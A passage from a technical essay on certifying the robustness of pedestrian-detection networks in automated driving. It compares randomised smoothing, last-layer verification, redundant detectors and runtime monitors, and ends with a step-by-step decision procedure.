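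*Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews certified defences for camera images and lidar data. It concludes that randomised smoothing strikes a good balance between certified accuracy and the computation it needs, and that it scales to large datasets with a loss of clean accuracy of at most 12%. Yin and colleagues also expect that certified models combining several sensors could keep a certified accuracy above 60% under attacks from several sources. Both figures are far from what a pedestrian detector needs. If half of all frames were perturbed, a certified detector that missed 12 percentage points more pedestrians on clean frames would have to miss at least 12 points fewer on perturbed frames to miss no more overall than an uncertified detector.

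For independent pixel noise, the arguments against accepting the accuracy loss currently outweigh those in favor, because the loss is large and the noise is unlike most of what a car encounters. The case for accepting a loss is stronger for changes in brightness and blur, which are common on the road and much easier to certify robustness against.

### Certifying fewer perturbations or classes

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to certify only perturbations described by a single number. Brückner and colleagues' runway detectors needed no certified training for this, and switching to average pooling lowered their mAP by less than one point. If the extra misses in the invented example fell from 2 points to 0.3 and the benefit stayed at 4, the break-even share would fall from 33% to 7%. The guarantee would cover only these single-number perturbations, so the safety argument would need other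 evidence for rain, dirt and everything else.

An engineer can also apply the certified loss only to pedestrians and cyclists, and train the other classes, such as buildings and parked cars, normally. Those classes may still lose some accuracy because all classes share the same backbone. The certificate for the chosen classes must also be strong enough to be useful. In Massena and colleagues' segmentation network, the guaranteed IoU for people was close to zero at the largest perturbation they tested.

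### Verifying only the last layers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoided retraining by verifying only the layers near the output. They studied an Audi network, a standby for another system, that uses camera images to compute the next point for the car to drive towards. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixel values.

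They therefore trained a small classifier to recognise a right-hand bend from the values of neurons near the main network's output. The verifier then searched for values of those neurons at which the classifier detects a right-hand bend but the main network's output is to steer far left. If no such values exist, the property holds for every image that the classifier recognises as a right-hand bend.

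Allowing the neurons to take any value would make the proof too hard, so Cheng and colleagues used only the range of values the training images produced. A monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves that range. Limits on single neurons were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. For example, if two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the limit on their difference removes 81% of the combinations the verifier would otherwise have to consider.

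The method proved that the network does not steer far left in a right-hand bend, provided the monitor gives no warning. It could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in such a bend. Cheng and colleagues suspect the network itself is the main reason. The classifier did little better than chance on another property, the presence of vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The network had probably discarded that information before its last layers because steering didn't require it.

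The guarantee is also statistical, because the small classifier can make mistakes. If it misses a right-hand bend in a share γ of all images, the proof does not cover those images, and the property holds only with probability 1 − γ.

For a pedestrian detector, the method has a more serious gap. It could show that the prediction head reports a pedestrian whenever the features indicate one. But if glare makes the earlier layers produce the features of an empty road, those values are normal, so the monitor raises no alarm and the proof still holds. Verifying the last layers doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can't replace a proof that starts from the image.

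### Running two networks side by side

A car can also run a small verifiable detector next to an accurate ordinary one. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy among the measures that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. The guarantee depends on how the car combines the two outputs. With the invented miss rates from before:

| The car reports a pedestrian if | Misses on clean frames | Misses on perturbed frames |
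|---|---|---|
| either detector finds one | at most 2% | at most 6% |
| both detectors find one | 4% to 6% | 10% to 16% |

Under the "either" rule, the car misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do. The combination therefore never misses more pedestrians than the better detector alone, so the break-even problem no longer applies. If the detectors failed independently, the miss rates would be as low as 0.08% and 0.6%, but two networks trained on similar images will make many of the same mistakes.

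The disadvantage is more false alarms. If each detector reports a non-existent pedestrian in 1% of frames, the combination does so in 1% to 2%. Hawkins notes that unnecessary stops raise the risk of rear-end collisions. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms but removes the guarantee against misses, because the combination then fails to report any pedestrian that the ordinary detector misses.

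The "either" rule keeps the guarantee only if no later step discards the verified detector's box, for example because it overlaps a more confident box from the other detector. The proof also covers only the small network. Ghalan and colleagues trained their small networks to imitate larger ones, but their proofs do not apply to the larger networks.

Switching between the detectors is riskier than combining them. If a gate selects the verifiable detector only when it classifies the image as perturbed, the guarantee fails whenever the gate misclassifies the image.

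A runtime monitor can take the place of the second detector. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor with a formal specification can act as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262 while the perception network remains opaque. Such a monitor can detect when the output breaks a stated rule, such as a pedestrian vanishing between two frames, but it needs another source of information to detect a pedestrian the network never detected.

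Of these options, two detectors with the "either" rule look best for pedestrians, as long as the car has the computing power and can tolerate the false alarms.

### A decision procedure

1. Obtain targets from the vehicle's safety analysis. These should include the highest acceptable rates of misses and false alarms for each class and distance, and the longest acceptable run of missed frames. If there are no targets, stop until the safety team has set them.
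2. Measure how often each perturbation occurs on the intended roads, and check that the perturbation set affects the network in the same way as the real condition does. If it doesn't and no better description is available, stop trying to prove robustness to that perturbation, and use tests and statistical guarantees instead.
3. Build an ordinarily trained network from layers that are easy to bound, and run the verifier on it. If it meets the targets, stop here, because certified training isn't needed.
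4. Train a verifiable version and calculate the break-even share for each class and distance, weighting misses by severity. Use this network alone if it meets every target and perturbed frames are more common than the break-even share.
5. Otherwise, run it beside the accurate network with the "either" rule. Accept the pair if it meets the targets for misses, false alarms and computing time.
6. If the pair fails, certify fewer classes or a smaller perturbation set and return to step 4. Stop once the set no longer includes the perturbations that step 2 found to be common. Then use the accurate network with tests and statistical guarantees if it meets the targets without a proof. If it doesn't, limit the car to roads and weather in which it does.
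7. After release, keep recording perturbations and missed detections. Return to step 2 if the camera, the network or the driving conditions change, or if the share of perturbed frames crosses the break-even point.
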